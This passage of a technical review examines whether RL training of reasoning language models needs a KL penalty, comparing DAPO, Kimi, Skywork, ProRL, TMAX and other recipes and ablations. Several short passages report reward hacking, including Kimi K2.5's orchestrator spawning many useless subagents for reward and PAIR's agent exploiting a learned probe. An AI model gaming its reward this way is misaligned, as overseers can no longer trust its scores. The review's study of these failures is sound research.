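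DAPO is built on verl, an open-source training library whose documentation recommends starting with a KL coefficient near 0.001. DAPO's argument for removing the penalty is a good reason to avoid a coefficient of 0.04 on very long answers, but it only weakly supports choosing zero over 0.001.

### What the AIME scores can attribute

DAPO also makes these changes to GRPO:

- **Clip-Higher** raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one alone, so that rare tokens can gain probability faster.
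- **Overlong filtering** ignores answers that hit the length limit. **Soft overlong punishment** instead subtracts more and more reward over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit.
- **Token-level loss** gives every token in the batch the same weight. GRPO gives every answer the same weight, so each token of a long answer counts for less.
- **Dynamic sampling** discards questions that the policy gets right every time or wrong every time, and samples more questions to fill the batch.

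The team added these one after another and recorded the AIME 2024 score, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. Two of its members also published scores from reruns of three versions in verl's *Recipe* (2025).

| Version | Original score, % | Rerun score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Naive GRPO | 30 | no run |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | no run |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | no run |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 | 44 |
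| + token-level loss | 42 | 50 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | 52 |

No row of the table removes the KL penalty, and the paper does not state whether the 30-point baseline had one. The baseline may well have used it, since the paper's formula for GRPO includes the penalty and verl's documented settings turn the KL loss on for GRPO and off for DAPO. The recipe page doesn't settle the question, because it lists training scripts for the three rerun versions but none for the baseline. If the baseline had a penalty, the team removed it between 30 and 50 points at a step the table doesn't identify, and at least one of the listed gains includes the effect of removal. If it had none, all 20 points came from other changes.

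Even if the table had included a row for the penalty, a small difference would have been hard to trust. Dynamic sampling added 8 points in the original runs but 2 in the reruns, while token-level loss added 1 point in the original runs and 6 in the reruns. The 44-point rerun used different hardware and older software, which may explain part of the discrepancy. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a 2-point gain is less than one problem. The maintainers of verl warn that reinforcement learning software is still fragile and advise users to change one thing at a time.

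The original table is not strictly cumulative either. According to the recipe page, the paper's best run omitted overlong filtering because it overlaps with the soft punishment, so the 50-point recipe leaves out the step that appears to add the first 6 points.

Dynamic sampling would also have changed the effect of a KL penalty. If every answer to a question is right, all the advantages are zero and the reward gives no gradient, but the penalty would still pull the policy back towards the reference model. The team found that the share of such questions kept rising during training, so in a penalised GRPO run, a growing share of each batch would only undo drift. Discarding those questions removes the cases where the penalty is the only source of gradient, so an ablation of the penalty could give different results with and without dynamic sampling.

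### Kimi's penalty has a moving anchor

Accounts of Moonshot AI's Kimi models appear to conflict. Lambert lists the recipes from K2 to K3 as having no KL penalty and no reference policy, yet the objective in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) contains a term that looks very much like a KL penalty. For each prompt x, the program samples K answers and minimises

L = E{ (1/K) Σⱼ ( r(x, yⱼ) − r̄(x) − τ ln( π_θ(yⱼ|x) / π_old(yⱼ|x) ) )² }

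where r̄ is the mean reward of the K answers and τ sets the strength of the regularisation. Differentiating the squared term for one answer and dividing by 2τ gives

−( r − r̄ ) × ∇ln π_θ(y) + τ ln( π_θ(y)/π_old(y) ) × ∇ln π_θ(y)

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient. The second is τ times the gradient of k2, the estimator that works correctly as a loss, with π_old in place of the usual π_ref. Kimi K2 therefore does penalise KL divergence, but from the version of the policy that generated the current batch. Lambert's description is right in the sense that there is no frozen reference model.

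Anchoring to a frozen reference and anchoring to the last round's policy differ more as the run gets longer. Under a frozen reference, the optimum is π_ref × exp(r/β), rescaled. If each round instead starts from the last round's policy and reaches its own optimum, the policy after n rounds is the initial model times exp(n × r/τ), rescaled. This is the optimum for a frozen reference with β = τ/n, so with τ = 1, two hundred rounds would be equivalent to β = 0.005. Real rounds stop well short of their optimum, and K2's use of the mean reward as a baseline adds some bias, but the pull towards the initial model still weakens as training goes on. RPG falls between the two because it replaces its reference only occasionally.

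This form may be easier to optimize. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the K2-style loss is convex in the policy's weights, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. PPO's objective without clipping is well behaved only near the sampling policy. The proof concerns how easy each round is to solve and does not show that the final model is better.

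The Kimi team also constrained K2 with a supervised loss on hand-picked, high-quality examples, to stop it forgetting them while it trained on a limited set of tasks. They credit this loss with substantially improving generalisation.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) keeps the penalty towards π_old but applies it to each token separately. At the same τ, this newer version restrains steady drift across a long answer far less than squaring the whole-answer change would. If 1,000 tokens each gain 0.01 nats, squaring the total change gives 10² = 100, while adding up the squares for each token gives 0.1. *Kimi K2.5* also adds a mask that drops the reward gradient for any token whose log-ratio to π_old leaves a fixed range, whatever the sign of its advantage. Ordinary clipping would still let the reward raise the probability of a token in a good answer after it had fallen by half, but the mask would not.

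### Which recipes use a penalty

In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on answers of up to 128,000 tokens. They adopt three of DAPO's changes, including the removal of the KL term, in a single sentence, and the only reason they give is "Following DAPO". Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets the KL coefficient β to zero for GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for the whole answer. It cites a GitHub comment for this setting, although it takes the clipping limits from the GSPO paper.

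| Recipe | Penalty towards a frozen reference | Restraint towards the sampling policy | Grounds for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | none | clipping, with a raised upper limit | argued, not tested |
| Du and colleagues | none | clipping that never acts | DAPO's example |
| GSPO, as configured by Hugging Face | none | clipping of whole-answer ratios | a GitHub comment |
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | none | squared log-ratio | stability, asserted |
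| *Kimi K2.5* | none | squared log-ratio and token masking | stability, asserted |
| Kimi K3, according to Lambert | none | token masking | Lambert gives no reason |
| GLM-5, according to Lambert | none | token masking | faster improvement, asserted |
| *DeepSeekMath* | β = 0.04 | clipping that never acts | part of the original GRPO |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | yes, with a strength that varies by domain | clipping | tuning by domain |

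Most of the newer recipes in the table have no frozen reference model, but nearly all of them constrain the policy in some other way. Recipes with no KL penalty therefore differ considerably in how freely the policy can change.

### The reasons for dropping it

Dropping the reference model certainly saves memory. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, so a frozen copy at 16 bits per parameter would take up about 2 terabytes, and scoring every answer with it would require extra computation. A penalty towards π_old needs no second model, because the program can record each token's probability before the update begins. A team could reasonably drop the reference model to save memory and computation, even if keeping it would slightly improve the results.

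Exploration is a less clear-cut reason to drop the penalty. verl's documentation warns that larger KL coefficients reduce exploration, and AgentMath gives the same reason for removing the term. A penalty does discourage answers that the reference model almost never gives, but it also preserves variety among the answers that the reference does give, as the formula for the optimal policy shows. DAPO reports a loss of variety in its early runs, where the policy's entropy (how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens) fell quickly and some groups of sampled answers became nearly identical. The paper attributes this to the upper clipping limit, which mostly held back tokens with a probability below 0.2. Raising the limit increased both entropy and AIME accuracy, but that result concerns clipping. The early runs are no evidence against a KL penalty if they didn't use one, and if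 they did, it was too weak to prevent the collapse.

Teams and commentators also justify dropping the penalty on the grounds that checkable rewards are harder to game than a reward model. DAPO's team rewrote competition problems so that every answer was an integer, which leaves little room for parsing errors. This justification applies less well to the recipes that followed. Du and colleagues found rule-based checking prone to misjudging complex cases, so they used a language model as the verifier. Part of their reward therefore came from a learned model again, but they still dropped the penalty, as DAPO had.

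For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, Kimi K2 ranks its own answers against written rubrics, some of which the team designed to stop reward hacking. *Kimi K2.5* describes a hack in which a model that coordinates subagents earns a reward for parallel work by creating many subagents without dividing the work usefully. The team countered this with a reward for subtasks that the subagents finish, and reduced both rewards to zero over the course of training. In these settings, the reward design protects against hacking. It is unknown whether a frozen reference model would have added any protection.

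### Drift from the sampling policy

The newest reason for dropping the penalty is that it limits drift from the reference model, whereas Lambert argues that the failures that matter in training for tool use come from a gap between the policy that generated the samples and the policy being updated. Agents may take more than 20 turns on one task. To avoid waiting for the slowest attempts, a training program may pause an unfinished one and resume it after the next update, so several versions of the policy contribute to one answer. A gap can also arise because the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights.

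Small errors add up over a long answer. Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities for each token differ by a random error of about 0.02 nats. Over 10,000 tokens, the total error is typically 0.02 × √10,000 = 2 nats, so their probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of about 7. A KL penalty towards the initial model does not correct this error, because it measures distance from a different policy.

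The new restraints act directly on the gap between the two policies. GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models drop the gradient for tokens on which the policies disagree too much. DPPO, which Lambert also describes, replaces the ratio of the two probabilities with an estimate of how much probability has moved. A token that goes from 0.1% to 0.3% has a ratio of 3, so ordinary clipping acts on it even though its probability rose by only 0.2 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 60% is 10 percentage points, but its ratio of 1.2 is within DAPO's limit.

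The evidence is mixed on whether drift from the policy that generated the samples matters more than drift from the initial model. The Kimi team call their mask essential for stable training on long tool-use tasks, but give no figures. Of the recipes Lambert cites for dropping the KL penalty, only TMax has a measured trade-off. The two kinds of drift are also not entirely separate in practice, since an ordinary penalty towards the initial model was enough to stabilise training on stale samples in Shah and colleagues' asynchronous experiments.

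Du and colleagues found contrary evidence when they generated long answers in segments, with policy updates in between. They compared two ways of handling the older segments. The first computed the clipping ratios using the policy that had actually sampled each segment. The second treated the whole answer as if the current policy had written it, which sets every ratio to 1, so nothing is clipped. The second method worked better at 4,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, and at 4,000 it nearly matched a run with no segments from older policies.

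The recipe they adopted therefore has neither a KL penalty nor any active clipping. To keep the policy varied, it skips very high-probability tokens in correct answers whenever entropy is below a target. The model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 70.9% to 85.1%. Training on single answers to mathematics problems may tolerate more drift than training on long sequences of tool calls, which would reconcile this result with Lambert's account.

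### How much adoption can show

The published recipes give little evidence that laboratories making the same choice about the KL penalty each tested it. A team that picks the DAPO settings in verl gets no KL penalty, and one that picks the GRPO settings gets one. Open Instruct, the library behind the OLMo 2 run with β = 0, has a default of 0.05, according to Lambert. The number of recipes that drop or keep the penalty therefore depends partly on which library and example script each team started from. If ten teams copy DAPO, their recipes reflect a single decision about the penalty, for which DAPO's team published no test.

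Selective publication also biases the evidence. A team whose run collapsed without a penalty would probably restore the penalty, change something else or abandon the run, and its final report might not mention the failure. Teams that saw no difference have little reason to report it. DAPO's 30-point baseline is an unusual example of a disappointing run that was published, but without its value of β it cannot serve as evidence about the penalty.

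The DeepSeek-V3.2 team adjusted the strength of the KL penalty for each domain and found that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. Because of that per-domain adjustment, the finding is more useful than another recipe that drops the penalty would be. Most of the scores that made penalty-free training popular, including DAPO's, come from mathematics.

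## Runs that switch the penalty on and off

A few teams trained the same reasoning model with and without the KL penalty, usually to decide whether to use it in their own recipe, and reported the results in a paragraph and a pair of curves. Removing the penalty mostly left accuracy on mathematics unchanged or raised it, but it made training collapse on some other tasks.

### Training a base model with no restraint at all

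Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with PPO on mathematics and reasoning problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They compared training with a KL term in the loss, with one in the reward, and with neither. The main recipe used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and sampled 64 responses to each of 128 prompts per step.

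That recipe makes exactly one policy update per batch, so clipping has no effect. Without the KL term, nothing in the objective kept the policy near either its starting point or the version that produced the samples, but training was still stable. The arm with neither term also had the highest average accuracy on MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

It is hard to say how much the penalty lowered performance, because Hu and colleagues show curves but don't state β, the estimator or the number of seeds for the comparison. The missing estimator matters most for the arm with the KL term in the reward, since k3, unlike k1, pushes a policy away from the reference when used there.

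The curves also don't separate training speed from final quality. The 7B model's reward and response length jumped partway through training. If a penalty only delayed such a jump, the run with the penalty would look much worse at a fixed step but might catch up later. Hu and colleagues report that both forms of penalty slowed training.

They count longer responses as a further advantage of removing the penalty, which is doubtful. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) trained a model to translate, and with β = 0 its responses first shortened and then tended to lengthen. Most of the improvement in translation quality came before step 400, before responses grew substantially longer. The penalty limited length but not quality, so length is a poor measure of reasoning ability, at least in translation.

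A second comparison in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* started from a Llama 3.1 model already trained on worked examples of reasoning. The best combination of settings again had no KL loss, but this time the measures were training reward and response length. Both are biased towards the run without a penalty, whether or not its model reasons better.

### A reference model left one stage behind

In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already wrote long chains of reasoning, in stages with a growing limit on response length. The first stage used k3 as a loss with β = 0.001. From the resulting checkpoint, they ran the second stage twice, with β = 0.001 and with β = 0. Both runs used a 16,000-token limit, 16 responses per prompt, two gradient steps per batch and an entropy bonus that switched on when entropy fell below 0.2.

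With the penalty on, the KL divergence from the reference model fell rapidly towards zero and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving significantly, whereas accuracy kept rising with the penalty off (β = 0). He et al. then dropped the penalty from every training stage of their released models.

Both stages used the original distilled model as the reference, rather than the checkpoint where the second stage began. From the first update of the second stage, the penalty therefore pulled the policy back towards the original model, which undid some of the first stage's training. The experiment is good evidence against keeping an outdated reference. A better test of the penalty itself would add a third run with β = 0.001 and the reference reset to the first-stage checkpoint, as the ProRL recipe does in long runs.

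It is also odd that β = 0.001 had such a strong effect. The policy must have diverged under the same coefficient during the first stage, since it later lost that divergence. One possible cause is that the loss, as printed, sums the penalty over every prompt in the batch, including prompts whose responses all earned the same reward. Elsewhere in the recipe, the team discards such prompts because they raise the relative weight of the KL term.

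Each point on the accuracy curve averages eight attempts at each of 30 problems. With only 240 answers, sampling noise alone gives each point a standard deviation of up to about 3 percentage points, and variation between training runs adds to that. A gap that lasts across many checkpoints is more convincing than a gap at one, but He and colleagues don't report repeating either run with another seed.

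### The difference when both runs are stable

*Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B using GRPO, with and without the penalty, and tested both models on five sets of mathematics problems. It reports final accuracy in per cent instead of curves.

| | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | MATH | NuminaMath | AIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.2 | 46.8 | 56.9 | 24.6 | 10.0 | 41.5 |
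| GRPO with penalty | 84.5 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 33.4 | 13.9 | 53.4 |
| GRPO without penalty | 84.7 | 69.7 | 68.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 54.0 |

Removing the penalty added 0.6 points on average, about a twentieth of the gain from GRPO itself. The largest gain was 2.1 points on GSM-Symbolic, and the AIME score fell slightly. The paper doesn't report the spread between seeds, and a gap this small could easily change sign in another pair of runs. Removal had the opposite effect on the paper's own variant of GRPO, which adds a second reward signal. The paper describes the gap as relatively small for every algorithm tested.

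One would expect a small β to have a small effect. *Echo Chamber* (2025) varied β in PPO runs on a 150-million-parameter model whose pretraining data included two kinds of worked mathematics. In one kind, TinyGSM, the solutions are written as code. With β at 0 or 0.001, the trained models performed similarly, and both answered almost entirely in TinyGSM's format. At 0.01, the policy did not converge on that format.

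The higher coefficient therefore changed which kind of answer the model gave. This fits the mathematical prediction that the penalty affects variety among right answers before it affects how many answers are right. So comparing a coefficient of 0.001 with 0 can show no difference even when comparing 0.01 with 0 would show one.

Mathematics scores alone may not show the full effect either. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trains a model on a reward signal that the model generates itself, without telling it whether its answers are right. Changing the penalty's strength had little effect on MATH500 and GSM8K, which resemble the training problems, but the paper calls for careful tuning of the penalty when the goal is to generalise across domains. An ablation scored only on problems like those in training would therefore not have shown most of the effect in this setting. The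 penalty probably matters more here than in RLVR, because a model can more easily earn a self-generated reward with wrong answers than a reward based on checked answers.

### Runs that collapse without the penalty

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) trained a model to reason about the layout of spaces it had seen. Training easily collapsed without the KL penalty (β = 0), but a coefficient of only 0.0001, a tenth of what the Skywork team used, prevented this. The paper suggests that the collapse may be due to something specific to this kind of problem.

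Such a weak penalty may matter partly because it supplies the only gradient when a policy fails on every response in a group. The usual optimiser, Adam, also divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a small but consistent gradient can still move the weights.

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 9B to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 tool calls per task. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and groups of 32 attempts, and planned for 500 steps, but runs often collapsed after about 300. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but gave lower reward overall than training without a penalty, so the final recipe sets β to zero.

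Ivison and colleagues describe this trade-off in one sentence, without giving a value of β or showing a curve. They measured reward, which here is a rough guide to ability. When they later had a language model audit the 14,601 original tasks, it judged 76% of the checkers too weak to test the finished work fully. An agent with a lower training reward might therefore have been no worse at the tasks.

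The trade-off also depends on how Ivison and colleagues pick their final model. They tested a checkpoint every 100 steps on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of terminal tasks, and kept the best one. If a run collapses at step 350, its step-300 checkpoint is still available, so making the collapse milder helps little. It would help more in a run meant to last several thousand steps, and they expect that longer training would improve their models significantly if they could keep it stable.

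Other changes made training more stable. Larger groups and computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision both helped, and switching from GRPO to DPPO seemed to limit collapse. Instability increased after about 10 turns and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than five turns. This supports Lambert's view that drift from the sampling policy is the more urgent problem for agents, though Lambert co-wrote the paper.

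*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports another collapse at β = 0. Its GRPO baseline trains small models from scratch, so there is no earlier model to serve as a reference, and the penalty (β = 0.04) measures divergence from the policy that generated the batch. Without this penalty, error rose during training when the only reward came at the end of an attempt. The result supports restraining a policy that reuses each batch for several passes, but it is not evidence about a frozen reference model.

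### What the comparisons measured

The table leaves out that last experiment and the two with learned or self-generated rewards.

| Experiment | Starting model | β in the penalised arm | Effect of removing the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | not stated | higher accuracy, faster training, stable |
| He and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B after one stage | 0.001 | accuracy kept rising instead of stalling |
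| *Self-Aligned Reward* | Qwen3-1.7B | one setting | accuracy up 0.6 points |
| *Echo Chamber* | 150-million-parameter model | 0.001 and 0.01 | no clear change from 0.001; narrower range of answers than at 0.01 |
| *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning* | vision-language model | 0.0001 | frequent collapse |
| Ivison and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 9B | "small" | higher training reward, worse collapse |

Most of these experiments compare β = 0 with a single positive value, which is a weak test of whether a penalty can help. A team that had tuned β as carefully as its learning rate might have found a value that kept most of the stability while losing little accuracy.

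Seed noise is a bigger problem for the rows that show small accuracy differences, where repeated runs are essential. The difference between a run that collapses and one that doesn't is far larger than ordinary variation, but collapse can also depend on the seed, so those results need repeating too. Shah and colleagues' earlier experiments, which used three seeds and several values of β, remain better evidence about accuracy than anything in the table.

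Every accuracy figure here also measures success on single attempts. Averaging over eight or sixteen samples makes the estimate steadier, but it does not measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose one policy solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never the rest. Both score 50% on single attempts, but with eight attempts per problem, the first solves 99.6% and the second still solves 50%. A penalty that preserved variety could make the second policy more like the first, and these accuracy comparisons would not show it.

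### Easing the penalty on some tokens

The ordinary KL penalty uses one coefficient for every token, though a few tokens may determine whether an answer succeeds. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, found such critical tokens when studying a small language model on a simple arithmetic task. They kept the penalty but weighted it by the pretrained model's certainty, so the policy can explore more freely where that model doesn't strongly favor one token.

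This made reinforcement learning more efficient in their experiments. The result suggests that a uniform penalty can fall most heavily on the changes that training needs, even when the total penalty is modest. But arithmetic with a small model is a favourable case, because a researcher can see which tokens matter. In a proof thousands of tokens long, the pretrained model may assign very high probability to a wrong step, and this weighting would then penalise correcting it.

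Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty towards the reference model could stop a policy's entropy from collapsing. The penalty kept entropy steady, but the model's performance got worse. They wanted to preserve entropy so that the policy could keep learning, but a policy can also stay uncertain because the penalty stops it from learning, so the penalty shouldn't be judged by entropy alone.

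They had more success restraining only the small share of tokens that contributed most to the loss of entropy. One of their methods applies a KL penalty to these tokens alone, measured from the policy that generated the batch. The penalty is selective, like the critical-token method's, but it also uses a different reference policy, so its success does not show that a selective penalty towards the original model would work equally well.

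### An anchor that stops pulling

Under some reward rules, the usual KL penalty loses its effect when the policy has moved furthest from the reference model. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a rule meant to discourage made-up answers, which gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts λ points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for declining to answer. A model that maximised its score would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% when λ = 4.5.

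Let the policy answer a given question with probability p = σ(v), where v is an adjustable number, and let v₀ be its value in the reference model. If m is the expected score from answering, the gradients with respect to v are

reward: p(1 − p) × m

penalty: β × p(1 − p) × (v − v₀)

Both contain the factor p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the policy stops answering. The penalty grows only linearly with the distance v − v₀, while p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially. The table shows the pull back towards answering, before multiplying by β, for a reference model that answers 88% of the time. The last column uses the opposite direction of the divergence.

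| Probability of answering | Pull from KL(policy ‖ reference) | Pull from KL(reference ‖ policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.065 | 0.87 |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.88 |

Never answering puts this policy 2.12 nats from the reference, so the total KL penalty is also small, at 0.02 points when β = 0.01. By comparison, answering loses an average of 1.75 points if the model is right half the time and λ = 4.5.

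This matters because one set of weights controls whether the model answers each question, so training on hard questions can also stop it from answering easy ones that it would get right. Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on factual questions, with three seeds. They chose a mix of questions on which answering everything loses points overall, and tracked 500 held-out questions that the model could answer reliably.

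Within ten steps, the median probability of answering those questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. At the end of training, the gradient from the reward was zero and the gradient from the anchor was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The average reward would have looked like normal progress throughout, because it rises from a negative number to zero as a model stops answering.

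In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left the KL penalty unchanged. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three seeds. The reward signal from the hard questions therefore caused the collapse, and the penalty did not prevent it. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it recovered about 6,000 steps later.

This result shows that having a reference model in the objective doesn't guarantee a useful pull towards it, although the experiment did not test β on and off. The runaway refusal also needs a particular kind of reward and training mixture, and other teams have trained models to abstain with λ = 1 without it. Che and colleagues' remedy changes the task rather than the penalty. The model must always answer and state its confidence, and the program using it decides which answers to withhold.

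### Answers the policy has stopped sampling

The last column of the table suggests another remedy, which is to penalize KL(reference ‖ policy). Its pull stays almost at full strength no matter how rarely the policy answers, and Che and colleagues prove that it would keep the answer rate from falling much below the order of β. GRPO's usual penalty, k3 used as a loss, has the same gradient on average as this divergence, so it might appear to solve the problem already.

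A penalty estimated from the policy's own samples can barely protect behaviour that the policy no longer shows, because the average pull toward the reference model comes almost entirely from rare samples. When only one sample in 10,000 is an answer, that sample has a gradient weight of about 8,800, and the other 9,999 contribute almost nothing. With 256 samples per batch, about 39 batches would pass between answers, and a program that caps the size of its updates would then remove most of the correction.

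*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) avoids this by drawing samples from the initial model. Studies commonly find that RLVR raises single-attempt accuracy but lowers pass@k, and the paper argues that neither standard choice prevents this loss. Training with no penalty does nothing to preserve solutions the policy used to find, and KL(policy ‖ reference) still lets the policy drop them. The paper replaces that term with KL(reference ‖ policy) or with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. This improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k on mathematics and on writing database queries.

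That result is the best reason in this group of studies to keep the starting model in the objective, and a comparison of the usual penalty with no penalty would have missed it. However, the new method changes both the source of the samples and the direction of the divergence, so an experiment would have to change only one of them to show which produces the gain. The method doesn't need a reference model in memory during training, because the program can generate the starting model's samples and record their probabilities beforehand.

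## Learning rate, run length and other limits on drift

Removing the KL penalty did no harm in some runs and made others collapse. Something else may already have been limiting drift in the runs that did not collapse. A small learning rate and early stopping both limit drift, and training on the policy's own samples tends to keep the policy near its starting point. These limits explain much of the conflicting evidence, but most experiments vary only one of them at a time, and few run for long.

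### SimPO at three learning rates

Users reported that the Llama 3 versions of the SimPO models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, so Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at several learning rates. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and zero-shot accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), all in per cent.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
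|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO kept two-thirds of the chat gain and lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K. Doubling the rate raised the win rate by 9.1 points but lowered GSM8K by another 19.6 points and MMLU by 7.4. Much of the forgetting that users noticed therefore came from the learning rate. This fits what Meng and colleagues suggested earlier, that a small learning rate helps keep SimPO near its starting point, though the table reports scores rather than drift.

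DPO lost 14 points on GSM8K with the same preference labels, so its reference model protected the same skill less. The comparison is rough because that test used different prompts and the table has no DPO runs. A lower learning rate would probably have helped DPO too.

The safe range of learning rates also depends on the model. On Gemma 2 9B, raising SimPO's learning rate from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ lowered GSM8K accuracy only from 88.3% to 87.4%, the same as before SimPO training, and MMLU accuracy from 72.2% to 71.5%. Meng and colleagues suspect some underlying difference between the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 checkpoints but have no explanation for it.

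### How a small learning rate stands in for a penalty

Adam rescales its updates, so a weight rarely moves by much more than the learning rate in one update, however large the gradient. After n updates at learning rate η, a weight has moved by at most about n × η. The KL divergence has zero gradient at the starting point, so at first it grows with the square of that movement. In the two-answer example, raising the log-odds of answer A from 0 to 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.030 nats from the reference, and raising them to 1 gives 0.111 nats. Halving the learning rate would therefore cut the divergence to roughly a quarter.

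A low learning rate limits drift less as the run gets longer. While the policy's divergence from the reference is small, ten times as many updates can produce a hundred times the divergence if they all point the same way, and about ten times if they point in random directions. With a KL penalty, the policy instead settles where the gradients of the reward and the penalty cancel, however long the run lasts. A low learning rate combined with a short run can replace the penalty, but a low learning rate alone may not be enough.

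A low learning rate also slows useful changes as much as harmful ones. In *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), models fine-tuned on their own correct answers forgot less at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ than at 10⁻⁴. But at the lower rate they did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs instead of two.

In *PAIR* (2026), a low learning rate seems to have held off reward hacking. *PAIR* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a multi-turn agent, using a learned probe as the reward and a light KL penalty (β = 0.01). Every learning rate tested from 10⁻⁶ upwards drove the reward to its ceiling within 100 steps. At 3 × 10⁻⁷, the reward remained usable for the planned 500 steps. The paper attributes this to the policy changing too slowly to learn to exploit the probe in that time.

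Slower movement may not fully explain why the low learning rate worked. By the n × η bound, the 500-step run could have moved a weight by 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, more than the 10⁻⁴ possible in 100 steps at 10⁻⁶. Smaller steps may have helped by letting random errors in the updates cancel out. Either way, the low rate might not still work after 5,000 steps.

### Moving the reference in long runs

In a long run, a frozen reference model becomes outdated. He et al. dropped the penalty after it pulled their second-stage policy back towards the original model. Other teams have kept the penalty and updated the reference instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first reinforcement learning stage with β = 0.001 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, in which the latest policy replaced the reference every 400 steps. Each step used 512 answers, so each reference was used for about 205,000 answers.

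The best-known recipe of this kind is ProRL, NVIDIA's method for prolonged reinforcement learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how NVIDIA used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁶ and β was 0.0001, with k3 as a loss. Training raised the model's average single-attempt accuracy by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming, 25.1% on science, 18.1% on instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

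The length of the run is harder to determine. The paper mentions "hundreds of thousands of steps", but its 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs come to about three weeks. Even 200,000 steps would then get at most 9 seconds each, including the time to sample long answers, so the figure probably does not count ordinary training steps.

NVIDIA's team did not reset on a fixed schedule. They reset when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving. A "hard reset" replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and also cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients. Training went through eight runs:

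| Run | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | All data except instruction following; unstable towards the end, with falling validation scores |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings |
| 3 | Added instruction-following problems |
| 4 and 5 | Penalised answers that failed to end properly |
| 6 and 7 | Two hard resets; 32 answers per question instead of 16 |
| 8 | Limit of 16,000 tokens instead of 8,000; back to 16 answers |

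Run 2 is the most informative because it differed from run 1 only in the hard reset, and validation scores rose again. But the hard reset also cleared Adam's record of past gradients, which an unstable period could easily have distorted, so that alone might have been enough. These runs also can't separate the effect of the resets from that of the penalty, which stayed on throughout. That would take a long run with a penalty and no resets, and another with no penalty but with the optimiser cleared at the same points.

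NVIDIA's team introduced resets because the KL term could come to dominate the loss, which is surprising at β = 0.0001. Using k3 as a loss may explain it, because k3 pulls very hard on tokens that the policy has made rare. Even at this β, the pull reaches 1, the size of a typical advantage, once a token is about 10,000 times rarer than in the reference, whereas the correct gradient would have a strength of only 0.0009. If such tokens caused the problem, the corrected weighting in *DeepSeek-V3.2* might reduce the need for resets.

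A β this small can still matter. The same value prevented collapse in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, and Zhang and colleagues found that it worked better than 0.001 in one of their RPG variants.

### Does a capable starting model need the penalty more?

*DAPO* and similar papers argue that a model learning to reason must move far from its starting point. *Scaling Up RL* argues that this applies mostly to base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA's starting model could already write coherent chains of reasoning, an ability worth preserving, and the team found that the KL penalty helped stabilize training and maintain entropy.

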